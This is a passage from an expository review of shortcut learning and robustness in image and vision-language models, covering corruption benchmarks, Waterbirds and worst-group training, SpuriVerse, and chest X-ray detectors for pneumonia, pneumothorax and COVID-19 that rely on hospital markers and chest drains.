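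Their score starts from the gap between a model's confidence and its correctness. If the model's top answer has probability $p$, the gap is $1-p$ when that answer is right and $p$ when it is wrong. Let $\Delta C$ be the change in this gap when the image is damaged. Let $\Delta S$ be the change in normalised entropy, which is 0 when all the probability is on one option and 1 when it is spread evenly. The Robustness Alignment Score is

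$$\text{RAS}=-\Delta C-[\Delta C]_{+}[-\Delta S]_{+}-[\Delta S]_{+}[-\Delta C]_{+},$$

where $[x]_{+}$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. A negative score means that the damage made the probabilities a worse guide to the answer. The second term is an extra penalty for becoming more confident while the gap widens, and the third discounts an improvement that comes with more uncertainty.

For example, suppose that a model chooses the right option with probability 0.9 on the clean image and 0.5 on the damaged one. Accuracy does not change, but the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.5, so RAS is −0.4. If instead the model chooses the same wrong option both times, and the probability of that option rises from 0.5 to 0.9 with the rest spread evenly over three other options, the gap again grows by 0.4. But the entropy also falls by about 0.58, so RAS is −0.4 − 0.4 × 0.58, or about −0.63.

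All 13 models lost accuracy on average across all corruptions and severities, from 4.0 points for Falcon2-VLM to 11.5 for Qwen2.5-VL, which was the most accurate on clean images. Across all models, 12.0% of answers went from right to wrong and 4.8% from wrong to right, a net loss of 7.2 points and a flip rate of 16.9%.

Sui and colleagues also report that mild corruption can raise accuracy while making the answer distribution worse. Their averages show how this can happen. The mean RAS was −0.709 for answers that went from right to wrong, +0.462 for those that went from wrong to right, and about −0.02 for those that stayed right or stayed wrong. If, on 100 questions, a slight blur turns three wrong answers into right ones and two right answers into wrong ones, accuracy rises by one percentage point. The three gains add about 1.4 to the total RAS, the two losses subtract about 1.4, and the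 other 95 answers subtract about 1.9, so the mean RAS is slightly negative.

The same averages suggest that the hidden damage is usually small. A right answer that survives corruption scores −0.019 on average, so most of the harm in Bench-C comes from answers that visibly change. Some surviving answers lose much more support, though, and anyone who relies on a model's probabilities would want to know which ones.

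### Whether more distortion means more difficulty

On average, questions in these benchmarks get harder as the damage to the image becomes more severe. In VLM-RobustBench, low-strength alterations removed 1.6% of the visual gain on MMBench and high-strength ones removed 9.7%. In Bench-C, greater severity did more harm to answers that were originally right.

Individual corruptions can break the rule that stronger distortion does more harm. Saxena and colleagues found that frosted-glass blur did the most harm at its low setting, less at medium and the least at high, on both sets of questions. The patch explanation does not account for this, since a stronger glass blur should disturb the patches at least as much. The mildest glass blur also lowered MMBench scores by 8.1 points, while the strongest darkening, which looks far worse to a person, lowered them by 1.6. Blur and darkening have no common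 scale of strength, so this second comparison shows only that human impressions are a poor guide to which distortions harm a model's performance.

Saxena and colleagues report many other reversals, but their counting method makes small ones look important. They count a reversal whenever a milder setting does more harm than a stronger one by any amount, so a difference of one question is enough, which is only about 0.1 points on MMBench and 0.2 on MMMU-Pro. They argue that the reversals are not sampling effects because every alteration is exactly repeatable, but repeating a run on the same few hundred questions does not show that other questions would give the same order. For example, Qwen3-VL-4B scored slightly higher on average on MMMU-Pro with damaged images than with clean ones, but the gain was about half a point, or two to three questions out of 532. If the single run on clean images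 happened to score that much too low, that would explain the whole gain.

Bench-C shows a different pattern that could also be mistaken for an improvement. As severity rises, scores for originally wrong answers get better on average, while scores for originally right answers get worse. Sui and colleagues interpret this as instability, and chance alone would produce something similar. If heavy blur reduced a model to guessing among four options, it would correctly answer about a quarter of the questions it originally got wrong.

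## Birds, backgrounds and other misleading surroundings

Blur and noise damage both an object and its surroundings, so researchers test whether a model relies on the surroundings by changing the background and leaving the object intact. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a widely used dataset of this kind. The task is to sort pictures into waterbirds and landbirds by the bird alone, so the background is a spurious feature.

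The birds come from an older collection of photographs labelled by species, which includes the exact outline of each bird. Sagawa and colleagues cut the birds out and pasted them onto photographs of oceans, lakes, bamboo forests and broadleaf forests. Seabirds such as gulls and puffins count as waterbirds, as do waterfowl such as mallards and grebes, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, list the sizes of the four groups:

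| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that predicts the label from the background alone gets 4,555 of these 4,795 images right, or 95.0%, and the other 240 wrong. In the validation and test sets, half of each kind of bird is shown against land and half against water. Sagawa and colleagues chose this split because the rare groups would otherwise have been too small to measure performance on them accurately.

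### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of a model's accuracies on these four groups. Take an invented model with the following accuracies:

| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 99% | 84% |
| Waterbirds | 60% | 96% |

Its worst-group accuracy is 60%. To get an average that reflects the training data, Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set. For the invented model this gives

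$$\frac{3498\times 0.99+184\times 0.84+56\times 0.60+1057\times 0.96}{4795}=97.3\%.$$

The model misclassifies two in five waterbirds on land, but they make up only 1.2% of the weight in the average accuracy. If it got all of them wrong, the average accuracy would still be 96.6%.

The choice of weights matters when comparing papers. Roder and Schweighofer report plain accuracy on the evenly split test set. On that set, the invented model would get 91.5% of landbirds and 78% of waterbirds right, so its plain accuracy would fall between those figures, well below 97.3%. The background rule would score exactly 50%.

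### Training for the worst group

The invented model's average and worst-group accuracy match those of a real network. Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50 that had already learned from other photographs and trained it on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, by reducing the average loss. It reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group. They then tried reducing the loss of whichever group has the highest loss:

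$$L_{\text{worst}}(f)=\max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,\ell(f(x),y)\mid \text{group } g\,].$$

This method is called group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. The training program keeps a weight for each group and increases it when the network has a high loss on that group's images. Images from groups with larger weights have more influence on how the network changes.

| Test accuracy on Waterbirds | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Worst-group training: average | Worst-group training: worst group |
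|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Stopping after one pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

With the usual settings, the network is large enough to fit every training image, including all 56 waterbirds on land. It may do this by memorising them, which doesn't help with new pictures. Once it fits every image, the loss is close to zero in every group, so worst-group training can barely lower it further, even though the network still fails on new waterbirds in forests.

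Regularization means restricting a network so that it cannot fit its training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues did this by penalizing large numbers inside the network 10,000 times more strongly than usual, or by stopping after one pass through the data instead of 300. A restricted network has to get some training images wrong, and the training objective determines which ones. With ordinary training under the strong penalty, the errors fell on the rare groups, and accuracy in the worst group was 35.7% even on the training images. Worst-group training kept this figure at 97.5%, and much of that accuracy carried over to the test images.

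The paper reports that worst-group training did not improve accuracy on the test set's worst group without strong regularization. This matches the results on CelebA, a second dataset in the study, where worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with or without worst-group training. On Waterbirds, however, worst-group training alone raised it from 60.0% to 76.9%, and regularization added another 8 or 9 points.

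Restricting the network made ordinary training worse. After one pass through the training data, the network scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% in its worst group, close to the background rule's 95.0% and 0%. This fits the theory that networks learn a strong spurious feature before the core feature. The network evidently learned something about birds as well during the longer training under the usual settings.

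Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. Under the strong penalty, worst-group training lost 15.4 points on the smallest group and 1.0 on the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group and $C$ is a constant. With $C=2$, which worked best on the validation set, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

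Much of the benefit seems to come from showing the network more of the rare images. When Sagawa and colleagues searched for the best settings for each method, ordinary training reached 63.7% accuracy in the worst group, drawing equally from all four groups reached 88.0%, and worst-group training reached 91.4%. Their average accuracies were 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.5%, respectively.

### Knowing the groups in advance

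Worst-group training needs a group label for every training image, so somebody must already suspect the background and record it. The labels don't have to be perfect. Sagawa and colleagues tested imperfect labels on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the network has to tell blond hair from dark and gender is the spurious feature. They replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which produced 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the correct labels and 37.8% for ordinary training with the same strong penalty. The method still relied on somebody choosing lipstick as a close substitute for gender.

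Later methods try to infer the groups. *Just Train Twice* (2021) trains one network normally, treats the images it gets wrong as likely members of rare groups, and trains a second network that sees those images more often. In *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023) reran this method and got 83.1% in the worst group, close to the 85.7% they got with worst-group training. However, they tuned both methods on validation images with known groups, so even Just Train Twice used some group labels.

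Knowing the groups is also not enough if some of them have no training examples. Roder and Schweighofer removed the 240 exceptions from the training set, leaving only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water. Worst-group accuracy fell from 74.9% to 33.4% for ordinary training and from 82.2% to 27.6% for worst-group training. The background predicted the label perfectly in both remaining groups, so a network could satisfy either training objective by relying on it.

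Their method creates the missing examples. People mark roughly where the bird is in 287 pictures, and a second network learns from these to separate birds from backgrounds in the rest. The program then fills the holes in the backgrounds and pastes birds onto them at random. Training on the new pictures raised worst-group accuracy to about 92% without using any of the original exceptions. The result is encouraging, but someone still has to know that the background is the problem. Waterbirds is also a favourable test, because its test images were made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. On generated pictures of dogs, the method had the best result in nine of twelve comparisons among methods trained on the task.

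### An artificial dataset

Cutting and pasting lets researchers make as many images of waterbirds in forests as they need. It also produces odd pictures, such as a woodland bird in the middle of an ocean, and some mistakes. *MaskTune* (2022) reports that some landbirds had the label "waterbird" because their species have similar names. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) describes a rebuilt version of the dataset that leaves out background photographs already containing birds. Such errors can matter a good deal when the smallest training group has 56 images.

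Joshi and colleagues object that Waterbirds is too simple, with two categories and a single spurious feature that is easy to learn. They also show that the results depend heavily on pretraining. When they trained networks from scratch, accuracy in the worst group was 12.8% with ordinary training and 50.7% with worst-group training. Several other methods also scored about 50%, which is no better than random guessing. The high scores in the original study may therefore depend on starting with a network that could already recognise birds and only needed to give more weight to the features it had already learned. Joshi and colleagues also selected a harder dataset from ImageNet, with four kinds of animal and two spurious correlations, and existing methods were not very effective on it.

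The same basic failure also occurs without pasting. On CelebA, whose photographs are unedited, ordinary training scored 94.8% on average but 41.1% in the worst group. Worst-group training with early stopping scored 91.8% on average and 88.3% in the worst group.

A network with a good worst-group score may still rely on the background. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) used heat maps that estimate which parts of a picture influenced the output. After worst-group training, the maps still showed reliance on the background, although worst-group accuracy was competitive. The maps are only estimates, but the finding is plausible because a network can use the background and still give the bird enough weight to get most pictures right when the two conflict.

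### When the background is good evidence

If a bird over the sea is too far away to make out, the background is a reason to think it is a waterbird. In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds and 98% of the birds on land are landbirds. Guessing from the background would therefore work well for unclear pictures that came in the same proportions, but it would not help on the evenly split test set.

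Ignoring good evidence makes a model less accurate on average. With the best settings for each method, average accuracy was 3.5 percentage points lower with worst-group training than with ordinary training. That means 35 more mistakes per 1,000 pictures, if the pictures have the same mix of groups as the training set. Only about 12 of those 1,000 would be waterbirds on land. If that is the ordinary network's worst group, raising its accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% prevents about three mistakes. A birdwatcher who wants the fewest errors overall would do better with ordinary training. Worst-group training could be the better choice if mistakes on the rare group are much more serious, or if the model will be used somewhere waterbirds in forests are common.

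In everyday scenes, many correlations hold often enough to be useful but not often enough to trust.

### Misleading cues in ordinary photographs

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (NeurIPS 2025), Yang, Lee and colleagues looked for correlations of this kind in large vision-language models. They were interested in cues that are "not necessarily irrelevant" but are not generally reliable. An umbrella usually suggests rain, for instance, but people also carry umbrellas in sunshine. The researchers started from mistakes that an existing model had made, rather than choosing a correlation and training models on it.

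The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks, and it got 11,225 wrong. They then asked GPT-4o which of these errors a spurious feature could explain, and to name the feature. This left 1,717 questions, of which two team members kept 194 after review. The prompt printed in the paper includes the statement that the error is "most likely due to spurious correlation", so this first screening was probably lenient, and much depended on the human review and the final check.

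For that check, the researchers generated ten pictures per question with the suspect feature and ten without it, keeping the correct answer the same. They kept a question if at least one of three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max) was at least 30 percentage points less accurate on the pictures with the feature. This left 124 questions, each with its original photograph and the ten generated pictures that contain the feature, for a total of 1,364 items.

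Ten pictures of each kind is a small sample. If a feature had no effect and the three models independently got half of all the pictures right, about a third of the questions would still pass by luck. Since 64% passed, luck cannot explain most of them, but some of the 124 correlations may not be real.

Backgrounds account for only some of the cases. In 37% of cases, the misleading cue is whatever dominates the picture, as when a figure jumping in the centre leads a model to misdescribe someone sitting in the corner. In another 33%, it is an object that usually appears in a different situation, such as ski poles held by someone who is walking. Other models assumed that a person near a lake was wet or that a mannequin was alive.

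Yang and colleagues compared 15 models' accuracy on SpuriVerse with their accuracy on 1,240 questions drawn at random from the same four benchmarks. Six of the models are shown here.

| | Original photographs | Generated pictures with the feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.0% | 41.6% | 77.9% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 50.5% | 83.7% |
| o3 | 31.9% | 50.3% | 85.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7% | 41.2% | 76.7% |
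| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9% | 24.0% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 47.2% | 82.2% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models, including the best scorer, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, did worse than guessing on the original photographs. If the pictures were merely confusing, the models should score near the guessing rate, so the low scores suggest that something leads them to particular wrong answers. The models come from several companies, so the problem isn't specific to GPT-4o.

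As with Bench-C, these questions cannot be used to estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because they were chosen from those GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. Some of those errors were due to chance, since GPT-4o got 17.3% of the questions right when it answered them again. Choosing questions that a strong model fails also tends to collect questions with doubtful answer keys, and the human review may not have removed them all.

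Yang and colleagues attribute the gap in scores between SpuriVerse and randomly drawn questions to the spurious features, but the two sets of questions also differ in many other ways, including general difficulty. A fairer comparison would use the generated pictures with and without the feature, and only the 12 models that had no part in choosing the questions. Small differences between models mean little, because there are only 124 original photographs and each is worth 0.8 points. The paper also gives two different scores for Llama-3.2-11B answering directly, 25.3% in the main results and 35.5% in a comparison of prompts.

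### What warnings and fine-tuning changed

Asking models to reason step by step raised GPT-4o's score on the original photographs from 16.1% to 25.0% but did not help the other two models in that comparison. A more specific prompt warned the models about spurious features and asked them to describe those features before answering. It raised GPT-4o's score to 41.9%, Llama-3.2-11B's from 35.5% to 50.0%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 37.9% to 51.6%. On ordinary questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 2 points and neither of the other models lost more than 2. The best result was still only 11 points above guessing.

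Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, had a much larger effect. Yang and colleagues split the questions by correlation so that the models were tested only on correlations they had not seen in fine-tuning. The figures are averages over five such splits.

| | Llama: original photographs | Llama: ordinary questions | Qwen: original photographs | Qwen: ordinary questions |
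|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| On original photographs | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| On generated pictures with the feature | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| On generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models can learn a general skill of avoiding shortcuts and looking at the whole scene. They take the drop in accuracy on ordinary questions as a sign that some of the models' usual accuracy had come from shortcuts.

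Another explanation fits these numbers about as well. In the generated training pictures, an obvious cue always points to a wrong answer, so a model could learn a new shortcut of rejecting whatever answer the most obvious cue suggests. This shortcut would work on unseen correlations of the same sort but fail on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. That would explain the losses of 14 to 17 points on ordinary questions. Adding ordinary questions to the training data recovered part of the loss but gave up part of the gain, so these results do not yet show a model that has learned when to trust a cue. Testing the fine-tuned models on matching pictures in which the obvious answer is correct would help separate the two explanations.

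### Models that never trained on the birds

Ordinary training on Waterbirds teaches a network the false correlation, so its failure is partly the researchers' doing. CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions from the web, can sort the same birds without any training on the dataset. It compares each picture with short descriptions of the two categories. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) gives its accuracy for all four groups:

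| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 99.1% | 90.5% |
| Waterbirds | 70.1% | 88.3% |

CLIP's accuracy fell by 18 points when waterbirds were shown on land instead of water. Other papers report much lower accuracy for its worst group: 47.2% in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) and 31.5% in Roder and Schweighofer's study. The result can vary with the version of CLIP and the wording of the descriptions, so no single number represents CLIP's performance on Waterbirds.

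Some of these errors may come from how the task defines its classes rather than from a shortcut. Waterbirds counts a bird as a waterbird only if its species is on a particular list, so a kingfisher is labelled a landbird even though it catches fish. A network trained on the dataset learns these conventions from the labels, but CLIP hasn't been given them, and in ordinary English a bird sitting on a lake might reasonably be called a waterbird. Because the conventions are the same on land and on water, comparing the two backgrounds is more informative than the overall score.

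Instructions can partly substitute for training. When Roder and Schweighofer told Qwen3-VL, a newer vision-language model, to ignore the background, it reached 70.6% in the worst group, close to the 74.9% of their ordinarily trained network. It performed significantly worse without the instruction.

Models not trained on the task did much better on Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. CLIP's worst-group accuracy ranged from 79.6% to 92.4% across its six tests, and in four of them CLIP beat or nearly matched the best network trained on the task. Roder and Schweighofer suggest this is because dogs are common in CLIP's training data and these breeds have no strong link to particular backgrounds. That seems sensible, because waterbirds really are photographed near water, while there is little reason for corgis to appear mostly in snow or on beaches.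 Dog breeds may also be clearer categories than "waterbird" and "landbird".

The failure that Waterbirds demonstrates can therefore occur without any training on the task, but it depends on which correlations were in the model's original training data. The remedy, worst-group training, is harder to apply to such models because it requires someone to count and label the groups. Sagawa and colleagues could do this for the 4,795 pictures they made themselves, but Yang and colleagues consider it impractical for web-scale data.

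## Medical models: marks on X-rays and the wording of patients' messages

Hospitals record where and how they take each X-ray, so medical researchers can often check for spurious cues that would be hard to trace in web photographs. An X-ray contains information besides the patient's anatomy, such as a letter marking the left or right side, tubes and wires, and contrast that varies by scanner. None of these is a sign of disease, but many correlate with a diagnosis because sicker patients end up in particular hospitals and wards and receive particular treatments.

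### Pneumonia and the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether models that detect pneumonia also work at hospitals that supplied none of their training images. They used 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana ones.

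Accuracy is a poor measure for such data, since a program that always answers "no pneumonia" would be correct about 99% of the time at the NIH. Medical studies usually report the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, instead. This is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

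| AUC | NIH images | Mount Sinai images | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Trained on Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Trained on both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals was no better within either hospital than the network trained on that hospital alone. Yet its AUC was 0.931 when the test mixed images from the two. Much of this score can come from recognising the hospital. At the two hospitals' overall rates, about 92% of the images with pneumonia in the mixed test would come from Mount Sinai, compared with about 20% of those without. If one image of each kind is drawn at random, a rule that ignores the lungs and scores every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image ranks the pair correctly in 0.92 × 0.80, or about 74%, of cases. In another 25%, both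 images come from the same hospital, and a random guess is right half the time. Together these give an AUC of 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule.

A separate network identified the hospital from the image alone for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai ones. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place at the edge of the picture to show left and right. But the network didn't need the marker, since when the researchers divided images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty.

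A network can recognise the hospital, but the pneumonia detector may not do so. To test this, the researchers assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In each set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how those cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH / Mount Sinai | AUC on the two training hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
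| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital correlated with the diagnosis, the better the network did on images from the training hospitals, but this advantage did not carry over to Indiana. This is strong evidence that the networks used signs of which hospital an image came from, because the researchers varied the correlation while keeping the overall rate of pneumonia the same. It doesn't show which mark the networks used. The drop in performance at Indiana is also uncertain, because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval is 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced network and 0.552 to 0.730 for the most unbalanced one.

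In the first table, the network trained on both hospitals also had the highest AUC at Indiana, although with so few cases this could be luck. Pooling the data made the internal score far too optimistic, but there is no sign that it made the network worse at a new hospital. Some of the decline between hospitals may come from differences in labeling rather than shortcuts. Mount Sinai's labels counted an image as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the others used.

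Training and using a model at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could identify without error whether a portable X-ray came from the wards or the emergency department. Zech and colleagues later found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a model could use differences between the scanners to help predict pneumonia there too.

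### Collapsed lungs and the chest drain

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain to let the air out. The drain is easy to see on an X-ray, even when the collapsed lung is not.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network trained on the same NIH collection. A radiologist looked through its mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. He then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set for the presence of a drain, and 80% had one. The network's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain, 0.77 for cases without and 0.87 overall. (If both groups had been compared with the same negative images, the overall figure would be 0.8 × 0.94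 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.91. The paper does not explain the difference.)

The cases without a drain matter most to a hospital, because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal and patients with drains have already been diagnosed. This study did not test at other hospitals, and doing so might not have exposed the weakness. As Zech and colleagues point out, hospitals everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains, so a network that relies on drains could do well at all of them and still be of little use in an emergency department.

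The evidence that the drain was the cause is weaker here than in the pneumonia study. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared two groups of patients rather than adding drains to images or removing them, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how far the lung had collapsed. A gap between groups can also occur without a shortcut. In the same paper, a different network found 98.1% of hip fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones, presumably because subtle fractures are harder to see.

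Later work makes the drain explanation more likely. Earlier studies had found that pneumothorax detectors perform differently for men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports a significant gap on a second X-ray collection, CheXpert, where the share of patients with drains differs by sex. After the researchers balanced the data for drains, the gap was no longer significant. Balancing can also remove significance by shrinking the sample, but the result is what one would expect if the network relied on drains.

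It took a radiologist to notice the drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried an automatic method, which groups images by the network's internal representation of them and then looks for clusters with many errors. Among the images of collapsed lungs, 17% of those in the high-error cluster showed drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. A person would still have to look at the two clusters to work out how they differed. On a set of bone X-rays, the method failed to separate the groups that the researchers already knew about.

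### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained networks to detect the disease on chest X-rays. Because few hospitals had published such images, they often took all the positive images from one source and all the negative ones from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee studied what networks learn when trained to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021). DeGrave explains in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that most groups had released instructions for building their models but not the trained models, so the team built its own versions. One training set combined 408 positive images, taken mostly from figures in scientific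 publications, with the 112,120 NIH images as negatives. The other used images from the Valencia region of Spain, with 1,596 positives from several hospitals and 96,270 negatives from one.

Both sets of networks had an AUC of about 0.99 on new images from the same sources. When DeGrave and colleagues tested each set on the other's images, the AUC fell to between 0.70 and 0.76. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing. The result for the Spanish data was surprising because its positive and negative images came from the same region and research team.

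The researchers checked some other possible reasons for the fall. Simpler networks did no better on outside images, so the size of the network didn't explain it. Another possible reason was that images from publications might show more obvious disease than images of everyone with a positive laboratory test. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

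The researchers then exchanged the left-right markers in one pair of X-rays, one positive and one negative. The network's estimate for the negative patient rose from about one in a million to almost exactly 50%. For the positive patient it fell only from 99.995% to about 99%, so the exchange did not reverse either answer outright. As a control, they exchanged 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size. Only four of them raised the negative patient's estimate by more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive patient's by as much. This paired test with a noise floor shows directly that the marker affected the output. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture, where they tended to appear in the positive images, also raised the estimate, but only to about 1%.

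Shortcuts may also account for some of the success on outside images. Networks were able to recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front, at both familiar and new hospitals. If either is correlated with COVID-19 in both places, a network could use it and still perform well on the outside images. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of disease. The marker experiment and the fall in AUC support the general point, but the exact share is less certain, because a network that can recognise a patient's sex may not use it for the diagnosis.

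*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found no clinically viable X-ray models. Better data collection seems to help with some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of difference between positive and negative images. They found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a popular dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of those three came from the Spanish organisation that supplied DeGrave and colleagues' positive images, so a dataset can pass a check for sharpness and contrast and still contain misleading markers. DeGrave and Janizek advise that every hospital in a study should supply both positive and negative cases, which would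 stop a model from using the hospital alone to predict the diagnosis.

### Attribution maps

DeGrave and colleagues chose the markers using attribution maps (also called saliency maps), which score how much each part of an image contributed to a model's output. Their method gradually blends a reference image into the patient's X-ray, adding up how strongly the output responds to each pixel along the way, and averages the results over many reference images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted markers, arrows, image edges and the area below the lungs.

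An attribution map shows which parts of an image influenced a network's output, but a shortcut may not be confined to particular parts. Differences in contrast or sharpness affect the whole picture, and most regions of an NIH image were enough to identify the hospital. A map could highlight the lungs because the network detects pneumonia there or because it detects the scanner's contrast there, and the two maps would look the same. Attribution methods can also produce convincing maps for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, as Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) note in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*.

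Another common approach is to cover part of an image with a grey or black square and measure how the output changes. But the network may be reacting to the square itself, since it has probably never seen an X-ray with a square on it. Researchers call this missingness bias. Kang and colleagues avoid it by using a property of vision transformers, a newer type of image model that cuts a picture into patches and can run with some of them missing. Their model cuts each picture into 196 patches. If $\hat{y}$ is its confidence in the correct label and $\hat{y}_{-k}$ is its confidence without patch $k$, then the influence of that patch is

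$$\delta_k=\hat{y}-\hat{y}_{-k}.$$

People have already drawn a box around the object in each picture. Kang and colleagues compare the patches outside the box with those inside it in two ways:

$$\text{A-TSI}=\frac{\text{mean influence outside the box}}{\text{mean influence inside the box}},\qquad \text{M-TSI}=\frac{\text{largest influence outside the box}}{\text{largest influence inside the box}}.$$

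A value above 1 means that the surroundings had more influence than the object. Suppose the average influence is 0.004 inside the box and 0.001 outside it. Suppose also that the strongest patch inside has an influence of 0.02, while a patch in the corner containing a watermark has 0.06. A-TSI is then 0.25, which looks reassuring, but M-TSI is 3, which reveals the watermark's influence.

On ImageNet, Kang and colleagues found that models of the same design relied on an object's surroundings to very different degrees depending on how they were trained. For some categories, several models relied on surroundings such as watermarks in many of the images. The study also applied the method to breast masses.

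The method fixes one fault of attribution maps but leaves others. If an X-ray has two copies of a marker, both could get an influence of zero because removing one leaves the other visible, just as removing only the outline or only the fur would not have affected the imagined cat network. A hospital's contrast would also get an influence of zero, because it is still visible in the other 195 patches. Removing a patch can also raise the model's confidence, so the average inside the box can be close to zero or negative, and the ratio then means little. The method also needs the box to separate relevant features from irrelevant ones. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes doesn't, for instance when the area of interest is very small. The chest drain is even harder to separate, because it runs into the chest and would often lie inside a box drawn around the collapsed lung.

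Attribution maps are therefore most useful for choosing what to edit, as in the COVID-19 study. A map that shows nothing suspicious is weak evidence that a model has no shortcut.

### Rewording medical questions

Language models can read patients' own descriptions of their illnesses, which contain different irrelevant details than X-rays do. Patients with the same symptoms may make typing errors, sound frightened, or mention having a husband when they write to a clinic. A paired test can show whether any of these details changes the model's advice.

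Most of the work described here uses examination questions or written case descriptions instead of real messages. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, tested two general models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, and three models specialised for medicine or biology on 100 questions from MedMCQA, a large collection of multiple-choice medical questions. The study either replaced medical terms with synonyms, such as "pyrexia" for "fever", or rearranged or rephrased sentences. The share of valid responses was 98–99% for the original questions, about 96% after the synonym changes and 93–95% after the sentence changes. The specialised models were no more consistent than the general ones.

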